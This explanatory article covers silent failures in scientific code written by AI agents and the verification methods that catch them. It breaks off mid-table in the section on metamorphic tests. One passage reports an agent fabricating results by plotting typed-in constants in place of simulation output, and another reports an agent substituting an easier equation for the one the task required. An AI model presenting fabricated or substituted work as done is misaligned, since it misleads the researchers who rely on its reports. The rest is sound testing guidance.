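# Silent failures in scientific code written by AI agents, and the checks that catch them

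## What a silent failure is

In scientific computing, a silent failure is a run that ends without an error message but gives a wrong result. Researchers encountered such failures long before language models could program, but the problem has grown since they began using AI agents to write simulations and data analyses. These agents are language models that can run code, read the output and decide what to do next.

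*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of physics papers for agents to reproduce, describes a case from condensed-matter physics. An agent had to recompute a susceptibility, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an applied field such as a magnetic one. The code had the right structure, but the agent had left out a single factor of i, the square root of −1, in one diagrammatic channel (one of the groups of terms that the theory adds up). Every entry of the result came out as NaN ("not a number"), the value that computers return for undefined operations.

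A lost i can do this much damage because i × i = −1. Without it, a term may change sign or turn from imaginary to real, and a later step may then divide zero by zero or take the square root of a negative number. Either operation can produce a NaN, which spreads because any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. The program can keep running through all of this. NumPy, the standard Python array library, uses the "warn" setting by default, which prints a warning and returns the NaN array. Only the "raise" setting throws an error, according to the NumPy documentation page *Floating point error handling*.

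Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, describe a failure that is harder to spot than an array full of NaN. It occurred in r.avaflow, a published, human-written simulator of landslides and similar flows, whose solver read two variables that it had not set. At the default settings the program multiplied them by zero, which is harmless when the memory happens to hold ordinary numbers but gives NaN when it holds infinity. A later safeguard replaced the NaNs with zeros, which erased cells at the front of the flow. The program did not crash and its output looked plausible, but after two simulated minutes the flow covered 13 percent fewer cells than it should have, and after thirty its height was off by up to 33 metres in places.

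### Crashes, numerical error and fabrication

A crash stops the program and usually shows the line where it happened, but a silent failure gives no such indication, even when the result is plainly useless. In one electrodynamics task, Qiu and colleagues saw an agent's scripts finish without an error and produce no data.

Silent failures are hard to tell apart from ordinary numerical error, because most scientific programs give slightly wrong numbers even when every line is right. Computers round numbers and replace smooth functions with values on a grid. Take a square plate of side 1 whose edges stay at zero temperature. If the heat starts out as a single smooth bump, sin(πx)·sin(πy), it dies away at a rate proportional to 2π², or about 19.74. On a grid with spacing h, the standard scheme replaces 2π² with (8/h²)·sin²(πh/2), which is about 19.58 for h = 0.1. The 0.8 percent gap is discretization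 error, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer. If a program using this scheme gives 19.2 on the same grid, it has a bug, because the scheme should give 19.58.

Here one can calculate both numbers by hand and so distinguish the two kinds of error. Liu and colleagues used the same property of the heat equation to check a small solver. Its output differed from the exact grid solution by between 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is only rounding error.

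For most problems, the tester has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that a test accepts. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) argue in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* that tolerances must suit the quantity being tested, so that the test accepts numerical discrepancies but rejects implementation errors. Tolerances are easy to get wrong. When Liu and colleagues planted defects to test their own grading program, it accepted a run that had dropped from double precision (about 16 digits) to single precision (about 7), because it had set its tolerance by the precision it found in the output rather than the precision the task required.

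Fabrication is different from silent failure. In another task set by Qiu and colleagues, an agent had to simulate a chain of quantum particles by a method that sweeps back and forth along the chain. The code never did the sweeps, and the figure scripts drew decay curves from formulas with constants already typed in, so the plotted numbers did not come from the simulation. In a silent failure, the program does carry out a computation, but it is the wrong one. Reading the code for typed-in answers can therefore expose a fabrication, but it will not find a silent failure such as a wrong sign.

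### Where errors enter

The equation may be wrong before the agent writes any code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that agents implementing models from published descriptions tended to copy the mistakes in them. An agent may also substitute an easier equation. One nuclear-physics task in PRBench called for the full Skyrme–Hartree–Fock equations, in which protons and neutrons move in a field they create themselves, so the program has to solve for the particles and the field together. The agent instead solved the equation for a single particle in a fixed field. Binding energies and nuclear radii came out reasonably well, and a check of the radii alone would have passed the program. But the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, where the benchmark allowed 0.5.

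Other silent failures are transcription errors, such as the missing i. In another example, from a task on atoms in strong laser fields, the agent described the equations correctly in its notes but reversed a condition in the code. The condition determined which electrons could tunnel out of the atom, so the simulation left out the channels that mattered most.

Code can also fail silently when each piece is correct on its own but the pieces use different conventions or units. For example, Fourier-transform routines store their values in a particular order, and a step called fftshift rearranges them. An agent that omitted this step moved the centre of a reconstructed laser pulse from 0 to −500 femtoseconds, leaving almost nothing in the window it was supposed to plot. In a calculation of the strong nuclear force, an agent replaced the quark mass used in the paper with a more modern parameter,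 κ. It then read the letter k in the paper as κ, although k stood for the string tension.

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, found a silent failure in code for CAMB, a program that calculates the statistics of the cosmic microwave background. By default, CAMB multiplies the strength of the signal at each angular scale ℓ by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π. In most runs of one task, the agent omitted the option that turns this off, and the amplitude was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now very old, so the case is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often current agents make them. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, gives a medical example from tests of his own software. Code for reconstructing a CT scan assumed that the scanner had turned through 360 degrees when it had turned through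 180, and the image showed doubled edges and streaks.

A numerical method can fail even when the equations and units are right. Suppose a quantity decays at rate λ and the program advances it in steps of length h by the simplest rule, which multiplies it by 1 − λh each time. If λh is above 2, the value grows without limit and somebody will notice. At λh = 1.5, the value halves and changes sign at every step, whereas the true value would fall to 22 percent of its previous size and keep its sign. Nothing overflows, and a plot of the magnitude alone looks like decay. An iterative solver can also fail silently if it reaches its step limit and simply returns its last guess.

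A method can also converge properly but to the wrong solution, so convergence alone is weak evidence that a result is correct. For example, Newton's method applied to x² = 2 finds −1.414 if it starts from −1, which satisfies the equation but is wrong if x is a length. Realistic physics problems often have many solutions, and Qiu and colleagues saw agents settle on a wrong one after choosing a poor starting point or step size, or after losing track of the solution branch they were meant to follow.

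Errors can also enter after the main computation. In another CAMB task, the agent correctly computed how well a procedure removed distortion at each angular scale, but then averaged the whole curve into one number. Rawat and Flek also gave an agent supernova data and a deliberately naive request to estimate quantities including the Hubble constant (the universe's expansion rate). These data cannot determine the constant without independent knowledge of the supernovae's true brightness. The agent reported a value anyway, with a spread that only reflected the range of 50 to 90 assumed in the fit. In the same runs, the estimate of dark energy was close to the published one.

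### Code verification, validation and the oracle problem

Computational scientists use two kinds of checks to catch such errors. Code verification checks that a program solves its stated equations correctly, and validation checks that those equations describe the real system well enough. Verification is mathematical, so even a program for heat flow in an imaginary metal can pass it, whereas validation requires measurements of the real system.

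Verification should come first because errors can cancel. A wrong sign in the code and a badly chosen friction coefficient may together reproduce one experiment well but fail on the next. Most of the errors above are failures of verification, including the nuclear-physics case. The agent's equation described a nucleus poorly, but this was a verification failure because the task had stated which equations to solve and the program did not solve them. If the published description itself contains a mistake, a program can implement it faithfully and pass verification. Finding the mistake then requires measurements or a reader who knows the physics.

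Both activities need something to compare with. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing with language models, divides every test into an input, the program, its output and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. More exactly, an oracle is any independent source of the right answer. In the review's example, a function that recognises leap years returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the tester must know independently that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

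The leap-year rule is easy to look up, but research code often has no oracle because people write it to find answers they do not know. In "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if one exists in principle but working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Her examples included programs written to find an unknown answer. She still saw ways to test such programs. A tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one, can try simpler inputs whose answers are known, or can compare the output with that of a second program written independently to the same specification.

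Several runs of the same AI agent can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents on general software tasks, found that when a model failed a task silently in all five runs, its five wrong patches were nearly identical. Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks, where the obvious reading of the problem pointed away from the real fix.

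### What an agent learns from running its code

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a program, the harness runs it and returns whatever it printed, and the model either submits the program or revises it and runs it again. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, limits and rules for submitting work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and the harness as one unit for testing, and warns that mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns.

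This loop handles crashes well. Liu and colleagues deliberately misplaced some of the data in a job for two graphics processors. The job ran for 150 seconds, then stopped with an error message that named the two devices involved. The repair took one line, and the corrected job started 29 seconds after the failure and ran to the end. They still count its numerical output as unverified because they had not yet run the independent check they had written for it.

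Their caution makes sense because a program can end normally and still be wrong. When a program finishes, it returns a number called the exit code to the operating system, and by convention zero means success. For a Python script, zero normally means only that no error went unhandled. A script can return zero after filling an array with NaN, and r.avaflow could return it after erasing part of a simulated landslide. An error that produces a message gives the agent something to fix, while an error that produces none tends to stay in through the loop. Silent errors therefore probably make up a larger share of the errors in the submitted program than in the first draft. Liu and colleagues propose counting a job as "completed" only when it has run successfully and passed a correctness check made for the task.

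An agent can print more than the program's final result and examine the output critically, but like a human scientist, it needs something to compare the numbers with. When the full answer is unknown, there are four main kinds of checks. The first is to run the whole program on a special case for which theory gives the exact answer. The second is to test single routines separately, on inputs small enough that the correct result is known. The third is to check that intermediate values stay within known limits, or that conserved quantities such as total energy stay constant. The fourth is to refine the grid or push a parameter towards an extreme, and see whether the result changes at the rate, or approaches the form, that theory predicts.

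## Testing against exact answers

Sometimes a problem can be solved on paper for certain inputs, which gives the tester an exact answer to compare with the program's output. If not, the tester can pick a solution first and change the equation to fit it, or compare the output with that of a second program. Large projects often combine methods. *Eilmer* (2022) describes a simulator for hypersonic flow whose tests include comparisons with textbook solutions, comparisons with solutions picked in advance, and small tests of single routines.

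### Analytic special cases

An analytic special case is a choice of inputs for which theory gives the exact answer. For example, a program might compute the energy of electrons in a bowl-shaped (harmonic) trap. If the tester puts in two electrons of opposite spin and sets their repulsion to zero, both settle into the lowest level of the trap. With a spring constant of 1/4 in atomic units, their total energy is exactly 1.5 hartrees (the hartree is the usual unit of energy for atoms and molecules).

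If the program returns 1.5, it probably reads its inputs correctly and has the right units, kinetic energy and trap. But the test multiplies the repulsion between the electrons by zero, so code with the sign of the repulsion reversed would also return 1.5. This particular trap also has an exact solution with the repulsion at full strength, where the energy is 2 hartrees. A program that had lost the repulsion would return 1.5 and fail this second test. Neither test covers three electrons, two of which must have the same spin and so obey extra rules.

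The tester should run the program that will produce the published numbers, without changing it. An agent that writes a short separate script for the special case has tested only the script. The same problem can arise if the program has a shortcut for zero repulsion that skips the general code. The program usually needs no editing for such a test, which *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) counts as the main advantage of exact solutions.

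The tester should set the tolerance slightly above the expected numerical error. Suppose a program solves −u″ = π² sin(πx) with u = 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. The exact solution is sin(πx), which equals 1 at the midpoint. On a grid with spacing 0.1, the standard scheme gives 1.0083 at the midpoint, even with no bug. A tolerance of 0.000001 would reject this correct program, while 0.05 would accept one that made the right-hand side 4 percent too large. A tolerance of 0.01 would be sensible on this grid, and 0.0001 on a grid ten times finer, where the expected error is about 0.00008.

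An iterative solver adds a further error if it stops early. For tests that measure how the error shrinks on finer grids, Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* recommends keeping this error and rounding error at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error.

Special cases are easy to run and good at exposing mistakes in units and conventions. If the agent that left out the fftshift step had run its code on a simple pulse centred at zero, it would probably have seen the pulse land in the wrong place. But a special case is often solvable because the difficult terms vanish, so the test can miss errors in those terms.

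Couette flow, in which a fluid lies between two parallel plates and one plate moves, is a standard example. The velocity rises in a straight line from zero at the fixed plate to the speed of the moving one. Viscosity enters the equations through the second derivative of the velocity, which, Roy points out, is zero for a straight line. The advection terms, which describe how the fluid carries its own momentum, are also zero. A program with twice the correct viscosity and a wrong coefficient on its advection terms would still return the right velocities, but it would get the drag on the plates wrong.

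Some early claims about the accuracy of commercial fluid-dynamics programs were misleading because they rested on tests on Couette flow and similar problems, according to Roache (2019) in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*. Roache also warns against exact solutions written as infinite series, which can be harder to evaluate accurately than the original equation is to solve.

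### Manufactured solutions

In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester first chooses a solution, then puts it into the equation to calculate the source term that would make it exact. A source term describes what is supplied from outside, such as heat or force. The program solves the equation with that source term, and the tester compares its output with the chosen solution. Roache and Stanly Steinberg set out the method systematically in the 1980s, and Salari and Knupp (2000) worked it out in detail for engineering programs in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*.

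Consider a metal rod of length 1 that conducts heat better towards its right end, so that its conductivity is 1 + x. Both ends stay at temperature zero. If u(x) is the steady temperature and f(x) is the heat supplied at each point, the equation is

−((1+x)u′)′ = f.

The tester might choose u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends as required. Its derivative is u′ = π cos(πx). Multiplying by the conductivity gives (1+x)π cos(πx), and the product rule gives the derivative of that:

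((1+x)π cos(πx))′ = π cos(πx) − (1+x)π² sin(πx).

The equation has a minus sign in front, so the source term is

f = (1+x)π² sin(πx) − π cos(πx).

The tester gives this f to the program, which should return sin(πx) up to discretization error.

The left side of the equation expands to −(1+x)u″ − u′. The second term is there because the conductivity changes along the rod, and it is easy to forget. If an agent leaves it out, the program solves −(1+x)u″ = f instead. At x = 1/4 on a fine grid, the program then returns about 0.643 instead of the correct value, sin(π/4), which is about 0.707. The test fails because the answer is 9 percent too low.

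A test on a rod with constant conductivity would miss this bug. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the forgotten term vanishes and the correct and faulty programs return the same numbers. Yet textbooks are most likely to solve the constant case, so a tester would probably try it first. One way to notice the problem is to remove the term on purpose and see that the test still passes. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), a set of programming tasks from computational mechanics, requires tests to pass on a correct program and fail on several known wrong ones.

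Even a well-chosen solution can mislead on a coarse grid. With a spacing of 1/4, the rod has only three interior points, and the two programs give these temperatures:

| Position | Exact | Correct program | Program missing u′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1/4 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| x = 1/2 | 1.000 | 1.053 | 1.037 |
| x = 3/4 | 0.707 | 0.746 | 0.776 |

The faulty program is closer to the exact answer at two of the three points. With a spacing of 0.01, however, the correct program comes within 0.0001 of sin(πx) everywhere, while the faulty one is still 9 percent low at x = 1/4. Testers therefore normally repeat the comparison on several grids and check that the error shrinks at the method's expected rate, known as its order of accuracy.

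#### Choosing the solution

A manufactured solution tests only the terms that it makes non-zero. Roache gives the example of a solution that adds a function of time, a function of x and a function of y. The cross-derivative of this sum, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y, is zero whatever the three functions are. If the equation contains a cross-derivative term, the program could have any coefficient in front of it and still pass. A product such as sin(x)·sin(y) avoids this.

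Roy recommends building the solution from smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, scaled so that no term in the equation is much larger than the others. A term that contributes a millionth of the total could be badly wrong without visibly changing the result. The solution must also stay within any limits built into the program. For example, if the program takes the square root of the temperature to find the speed of sound, the chosen temperature must stay positive.

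One solution can serve for many tests. Roache uses the same travelling sine wave for two different equations, recalculating the source term for each. The same solution can also test different boundary conditions. In the rod example, the tester could replace the fixed temperature at the right end with a fixed slope of −π, the slope of sin(πx) at x = 1. The correct answer stays the same, but the test now runs the program's code for slopes at a boundary.

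The source terms for realistic equations can fill many lines, so testers usually have algebra software derive them and write them as code. This step can introduce errors. Roache describes a study in which the software declared variables in double precision but wrote constants in single precision, which spoiled the first round of tests.

Producing these source terms takes skill and time. William Rider, an experienced reviewer quoted by Roache, considers the work difficult and prone to error. Roache accepts that it is a burden but argues that one general solution can replace about ten simplified textbook problems. AI agents may reduce the burden further. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that writes the code for manufactured solutions and their source terms, then runs the comparisons on successively finer grids.

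If one agent both writes the program and calculates the source term, the same mistake can affect both and go undetected. Suppose the agent that forgot the u′ term did so because it believed the equation was −(1+x)u″ = f. It would then calculate the source term as (1+x)π² sin(πx), and the faulty program would return sin(πx) and pass. The source term therefore has to come from the published equation, not from the program or the agent's notes about it. Algebra software applies the product rule correctly, but someone still has to type in the right equation.

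#### What the method finds

Salari and Knupp ran a blind test of manufactured solutions. Knupp planted mistakes in a fluid-dynamics program that Salari had written, and Salari then used the method to look for them. According to Roache, there were 21 cases, including one in which Knupp had changed nothing. Salari found all ten mistakes that affected accuracy. Ten is a small sample, and Knupp chose the mistakes himself, but he planted them in a full program with many options.

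Manufactured solutions have also exposed mistakes that nobody planted. In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Pautz applied the method to Attila, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory that calculates how radiation travels through matter. Some of the tests were so simple that the program should have had no discretization error. Attila represents the radiation within each small cell as a linear function of position, so it should reproduce a linear solution exactly, apart from rounding. The tester can therefore use a very strict tolerance for these tests, even on a coarse grid.

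Attila failed some of these tests at first. In a test where the radiation varied with direction but not with position, Pautz traced the wrong answers to mistakes in the routines that read the input. The same test also revealed that the program divided by zero when two of the scattering coefficients were equal. Later tests with infrared radiation revealed mistakes in how the program handled boundary data. After the corrections, Attila returned the exact answers. Tests with more complicated solutions, which did produce discretization error, then confirmed that the error shrank as expected.

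Pautz used many small problems instead of one that tested everything, partly because refining the grid in space, angle and energy at once would have taken too much computation. Small problems also make it easier to find the faulty code. The 2017 paper on free fluid flows mentions the related technique of removing terms from the equation one at a time. If removing a term makes the error disappear, the mistake is probably in that term.

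A program can pass and still have mistakes in options that the test did not turn on. Salari and Knupp claim only that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It will not reveal a mistake that only makes the program slow. It also does not show whether the boundary of a simulated wind tunnel is far enough from the wing, since refining the grid does not move the boundary. The test can also miss errors made after the main computation. If the tester compares the solver's raw output with the manufactured solution, the test will not catch a plotting script that later uses the wrong units.

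### Tests that could not happen in nature

Manufactured problems often look absurd to people who know the subject. In the rod example, f equals −π at the left end and is negative nearby, so something would have to draw heat out of the rod there while heating the rest. Fluid problems can require forces that no experiment could apply. Readers may wonder why success on such a problem should give anyone confidence about a real one.

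The source term need not be physically possible, because code verification tests the mathematics and not the physics. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which tests a toolkit for simulating plasmas, calls verification "a purely mathematical exercise". The program performs the same arithmetic either way, so if it drops the u′ term for an impossible rod, it also drops it for a real one.

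Roache argues that realistic solutions can make worse tests than artificial ones. In the thin layer of slow-moving air along a wing, for instance, the second derivatives in the direction of the flow are tiny, so a mistake in them would barely change the answer. With an artificial solution, the tester can make all the terms roughly equal in size.

I find the reply convincing for the equations themselves, but less so for code that switches on only in certain physical conditions.

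Programs for supersonic flow handle shock waves with special routines that a test with a smooth solution may never trigger. Roy described discontinuous solutions as an open research problem, and Roache cites several later studies that handle them with extra care. Turbulence models are also awkward to test because they switch abruptly between formulas.

A realistic manufactured solution can also help persuade people. Roache describes how Ed Bueler and colleagues built one for a program that simulates glaciers, at a time when many glaciologists distrusted such models. The solution also helped researchers interpret the disputed "spokes" of warm and cold ice that several simulations had produced.

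### Reference implementations and slow second versions

A reference implementation is an established program for the same computation. The tester gives both programs the same inputs and compares the outputs. Unlike the two previous methods, this works on the full problem, with every term included and realistic inputs. To grade functions written by language models, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues compare each function's outputs with those of a reference function on a chosen set of inputs. A match is only weak evidence that a function is correct for inputs outside that set.

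The two programs must also solve the same problem. If one uses a slightly different physical constant or grid, their answers will differ even when both are correct. A tester who responds by loosening the tolerance may let real mistakes through.

The bigger problem is that the reference may be wrong. Roy warns that agreement with an unverified program cannot verify another one, and that new programs often inherit mistakes from the older ones they are based on. Even a widely available program can be wrong, as the flaw in r.avaflow shows. Roache advises users not to assume that anyone has properly verified a commercial, open-source or government program. In *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf allow that comparing programs can contribute to verification, but say that better tests should come first. They call using such comparisons for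 validation "improper and dangerous", since two programs can produce matching results that don't match nature.

When no reference exists, the tester can write a second, simpler version of the code to test against. *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre, recommends writing a component in a "horribly slow but obviously correct way" with nested loops, then using its output to test the fast version. For a whole data pipeline, the guide suggests a short, readable program that handles a small part of the data. A person can check this program carefully before comparing its output with the pipeline's.

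Suppose a program adds up the energy between every pair of particles. The slow version pairs each particle with every later one, so for three particles it adds three energies. A fast version may instead fill a 3 × 3 table and add up all the entries off the diagonal, which counts each pair twice, so the program must halve the total. If an agent forgets to do so, the fast version returns exactly double the slow one's answer. Even correct versions may differ in the last few digits because they add numbers in different orders, so the tolerance for comparing their answers should allow for that and little more.

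Comparing fast code with a slow, direct version tests how the formula was implemented, but not whether the formula is right. If an agent misreads k as κ and uses κ in both versions, they will agree. The slow version also limits the test to small inputs. A thousand particles make 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but a million make about 500 billion. The test can therefore miss mistakes that appear only at large sizes. For example, if a program counts pairs with a signed 32-bit integer, the count overflows at 65,537 particles, and in many languages it can then turn negative without an error message.

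Writing more versions of a program does not necessarily solve the problem of shared mistakes. Engineers have long considered writing several versions of critical software and choosing the output by vote, on the assumption that separate teams make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to the software engineer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program went through a million tests. Many of the programs failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors did not hold for that problem.

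Interest in this approach has revived because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But the results in *Confident and Wrong* suggest that runs of one model probably share even more mistakes than the 27 programmers did. A second version is more informative if its author works from the original equations without seeing the first program, and preferably uses a different numerical method. For the heated rod, the author could integrate the equation twice instead of solving it on a grid. The first integration gives (1+x)u′, so the author doesn't have to write out the u′ term that the first program lost.

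## Testing single routines and bounding intermediate values

Even when there is no exact answer for a whole program's output, there often is one for its parts. In a simulation of a million particles, for example, the energy of a single pair can be calculated by hand in one line, though the behaviour of the whole system can't. A unit test automatically checks one routine against a known result. When it fails, it also shows roughly where the error is.

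To be tested this way, a routine has to run on its own, taking inputs and returning outputs. Agents don't always write such code. In the task on quantum chains, Qiu and colleagues often found the code for several required outputs forced into one long script full of special branches. A good place to divide a program is where it computes an intermediate quantity with physical meaning, such as a distance or a spectrum, because theory is likely to supply the expected value. The full program must also call the tested routines themselves, not copies.

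### Choosing the input, the expected value and the tolerance

Very simple inputs can hide errors. In suitable units, two charges q₁ and q₂ at distance r have energy q₁q₂/r. If the tester sets all three to 1, a routine that computes this energy returns 1 whether it divides by r, divides by r² or omits r. With charges of 3 and 5 and a distance of 2, the correct energy is 7.5, and dividing by r² gives 3.75. Inputs that differ from each other and from 0 and 1 are safer.

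A beam test by Mohammadzadeh and colleagues shows why a test's inputs should differ from each other. The routine builds a stiffness matrix, a 12 × 12 table that relates the forces on a beam's two ends to their movements. Two numbers, Iy and Iz, determine how strongly the beam resists bending in each direction. The test sets them to 8 and 6, and one of the deliberately wrong versions of the routine swaps them. For a square beam the two numbers are equal, so the swap would not change the matrix.

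A test's expected value should come from theory or a hand calculation. If an agent runs the routine and copies its output into the test, the test can only detect later changes. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, warn that tests generated from existing code can preserve its errors. In their system for writing combustion software, a human expert writes the tests before the agents write the code.

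A single routine often involves little approximation, so its tolerance can be just above rounding error. The beam test allows a relative error of 10⁻¹² in the matrix entries. But a tolerance can be too tight. Sharma and Raman require the mass fractions in a gas mixture to sum to 1 within 10⁻¹⁶. The nearest double-precision number below 1 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ away, so the sum has to be exactly 1, and rounding can make a correct program fail. For example, adding 0.1 ten times in Python gives 0.9999999999999999.

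Software defaults can make a tolerance looser than it looks. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also test how far the beam's free end moves under a load of 100 newtons, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹. But NumPy's comparison function also accepts, by default, any absolute difference up to 10⁻⁸. The expected movement is only about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ metres, so the test accepts errors of up to 0.03 percent. For a beam as stiff as steel, a thousand times stiffer than the one in the test, it would accept errors of more than 30 percent.

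### The missing array shift

A short unit test can catch the laser-pulse error from PRBench. The inverse Fourier transform converts a pulse's spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency, into its field, which gives the strength at each moment. Standard routines order each array with zero frequency or time first, then positive values, then negative ones. Most programs store times from negative to positive, with zero in the middle, so the code has to reorder the arrays before and after the transform.

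Take a simplified version of the agent's routine, with 500 points spaced 2 femtoseconds (fs) apart, from −500 to 498. The tester picks a Gaussian pulse, whose field and spectrum theory gives exactly:

E(t) = exp(−t²/2τ²), S(f) = τ√(2π)·exp(−2π²τ²f²), with τ = 30 fs.

Here f is the frequency measured from the centre of the spectrum. The intensity, exp(−t²/τ²), is the square of the field. It peaks at t = 0, and its width at half the peak height is 2τ√(ln 2), or 49.95 fs. The test gives S to the routine and requires a peak at exactly t = 0 and a width within 0.1 fs of 49.95 fs.

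If the routine omits the shift after the transform, the first array entry holds the field at t = 0, but the time axis labels it −500 fs. The peak then appears at −500 fs, the earlier half of the pulse wraps round to the other end of the grid, and the test fails. Between −200 and 200 fs, the range a figure might show, the intensity is below 10⁻⁴³.

An energy check would not have caught this. The pulse's total energy is proportional to the sum of the intensities times the time step. The shift only reorders the same 500 values, so this quantity is 53.2 in these units over the full grid, with or without the shift. The average arrival time is also a poor check, because the two halves of the pulse sit at opposite ends of the grid and nearly cancel, which gives an average of −19 fs instead of −500.

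The intensity test can also miss sign errors. The spectrum also needs reordering before the transform, and without that step every second value of the field has the wrong sign. Squaring the field removes the signs, so the intensity does not change. A stricter test compares the field itself with the formula at all 500 points. It also catches a missing division by the time step, which doubles the field on this grid but would change nothing on a grid with a step of 1 fs.

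In the same PRBench task, the agent overestimated the pulse's chirp, the drift of its frequency over time, by factors of 20 and 62. A test without chirp can't reveal this error, but the tester can add a known amount. For example, a chirp of 900 fs² should widen this pulse by a factor of √2, to 70.6 fs, while twenty times as much would spread it across the whole grid.

### Bounds and invariants

When theory doesn't give an intermediate value, it may still limit the value's range. Densities must be positive, and probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. A programmer can write such a limit into the code as an assertion, a line that stops the program when a condition is false. This turns a silent failure into a crash. Sharma and Raman asked several AI systems to calculate how long hot hydrogen takes to ignite. The code from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, reached a temperature of −56,199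 kelvin, and the chemistry library Cantera stopped it with an error.

Sharma and Raman's checks include the gas law, the units of each quantity and the amount of nitrogen, which should stay constant if nitrogen does not react. Some checks of this kind can never fail. For example, many programs rescale the mass fractions to sum to 1 after each step, so checking the sum afterwards provides no information about the chemistry.

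A rough estimate of the expected size would expose the CAMB amplitude that was wrong by a factor of 100,000. Software that attaches units to numbers can stop a program from adding metres to seconds, but it won't detect a missing 2π or i, because these have no units.

#### Conservation and symmetry

An invariant is a quantity or property that must stay fixed, such as total energy or a symmetry. If a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, the tester can instead check that the inflow and outflow balance. For the heated rod from the section on exact answers, the heat supplied along the rod, 3π or about 9.42, must equal the heat leaving at its two ends.

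The program that lost the u′ term passes this check. Over the whole rod, the missing term adds up to u(1) − u(0), which is zero because both ends have the same temperature. Over the left half, it adds up to the temperature at the middle, about 0.98. The supply there is 3.14, but only 2.16 flows out, so the error is obvious. Checking the balance on parts of a system as well as on the whole is therefore worthwhile.

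Symmetry checks can also miss large errors. The stiffness matrix of a beam must be symmetric, but it stays symmetric if Iy and Iz are swapped. Tests that check for specific expected numbers expose the swap.

#### Patch and rigid-motion tests

Finite element analysis divides a structure into small pieces called elements, and engineers who use it have two standard checks of this type. The first, the patch test, checks whether an element reproduces a constant strain (stretching relative to length) exactly, apart from rounding. An element should do so because any smooth strain is nearly constant within a very small element.

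*A Proposed Standard Set of Problems to Test Finite Element Accuracy* (MacNeal and Harder, 1985) includes a test on a 0.24 by 0.12 plate with four irregularly placed inner points. The tester moves each point on the edge by 0.001(x + y/2) in x and 0.001(y + x/2) in y. The program must then calculate how the inner points move, and the results should follow the same formulas. For example, the point at (0.04, 0.02) should move by 0.00005 in x and 0.00004 in y. The stress should be the same in every element.

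The irregular positions matter because developers often test only squares, where errors in the geometry can vanish. MacNeal and Harder describe QDPLT, a plate-bending element in the engineering program NASTRAN. Developers had tested it on only one problem, a rectangular plate under a sideways load, and it later turned out to have many weaknesses. Agents' tests can have the same gap. Hamdi and colleagues describe solvers that passed the agents' own tests but failed on a distorted mesh.

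If an element passes the patch test, its results will approach the correct solution as the elements shrink, though MacNeal and Harder warn that this may happen too slowly to be useful.

The second check uses rigid motion. A body that moves or turns without changing shape has no strain, so a program meant for large rotations must give zero strain. The usual formula for small movements gives a false strain when the rotation is large. If a bar turns by 10 degrees, the formula gives a compression of 1 − cos 10°, or 1.5 percent. Sandia National Laboratories' *Element Basics* recommends a patch test that combines a rotation with a stretch.

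Testers can also count the ways an unsupported structure can move without storing energy. In three dimensions there should be six: three shifts and three rotations. With fewer, the simulated structure resists free movement, and with more, it can deform without resistance. Abaqus' *Eigenvalue extraction for unconstrained patches of elements* describes this check for a commercial program. The beam test in FEM-Bench only checks that there is at least one, so this part of the test would accept a stiffness matrix that had lost the other five.

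### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks whether the answers from two or more runs are related in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. Listing every route to check the answer would take too long, but if the links work in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the one from B to A. The tester can therefore run the program in both directions and compare the lengths. The review also reports that one simple relation of this kind revealed more than 100 faults in the compilers GCC and LLVM.

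The method also works outside physics. For software that measures gene activity by counting RNA fragments, *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* suggests duplicating the data for one gene. That gene's raw count should double, and the other genes' counts should stay the same.

Chen, Feng and Tse (2002), in *Metamorphic Testing of Programs on Partial Differential Equations*, tried the approach on a program that calculates the steady temperature of a square plate. The program improves its answer in rounds and should stop when the temperatures barely change. They replaced one variable name in the stopping rule, which could make the program stop too early. They then tested plates with equal temperatures on all four edges and plates with symmetric edge temperatures, and the faulty program passed every time. The second result isn't surprising, because a half-finished solution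 on a symmetric plate can still be symmetric.

Next they ran the program on finer and finer grids. At the centre of the plate it returned these values:

| Grid | Temperature at the centre |
|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 189.93 |
| 31 × 31 | 189.95 |
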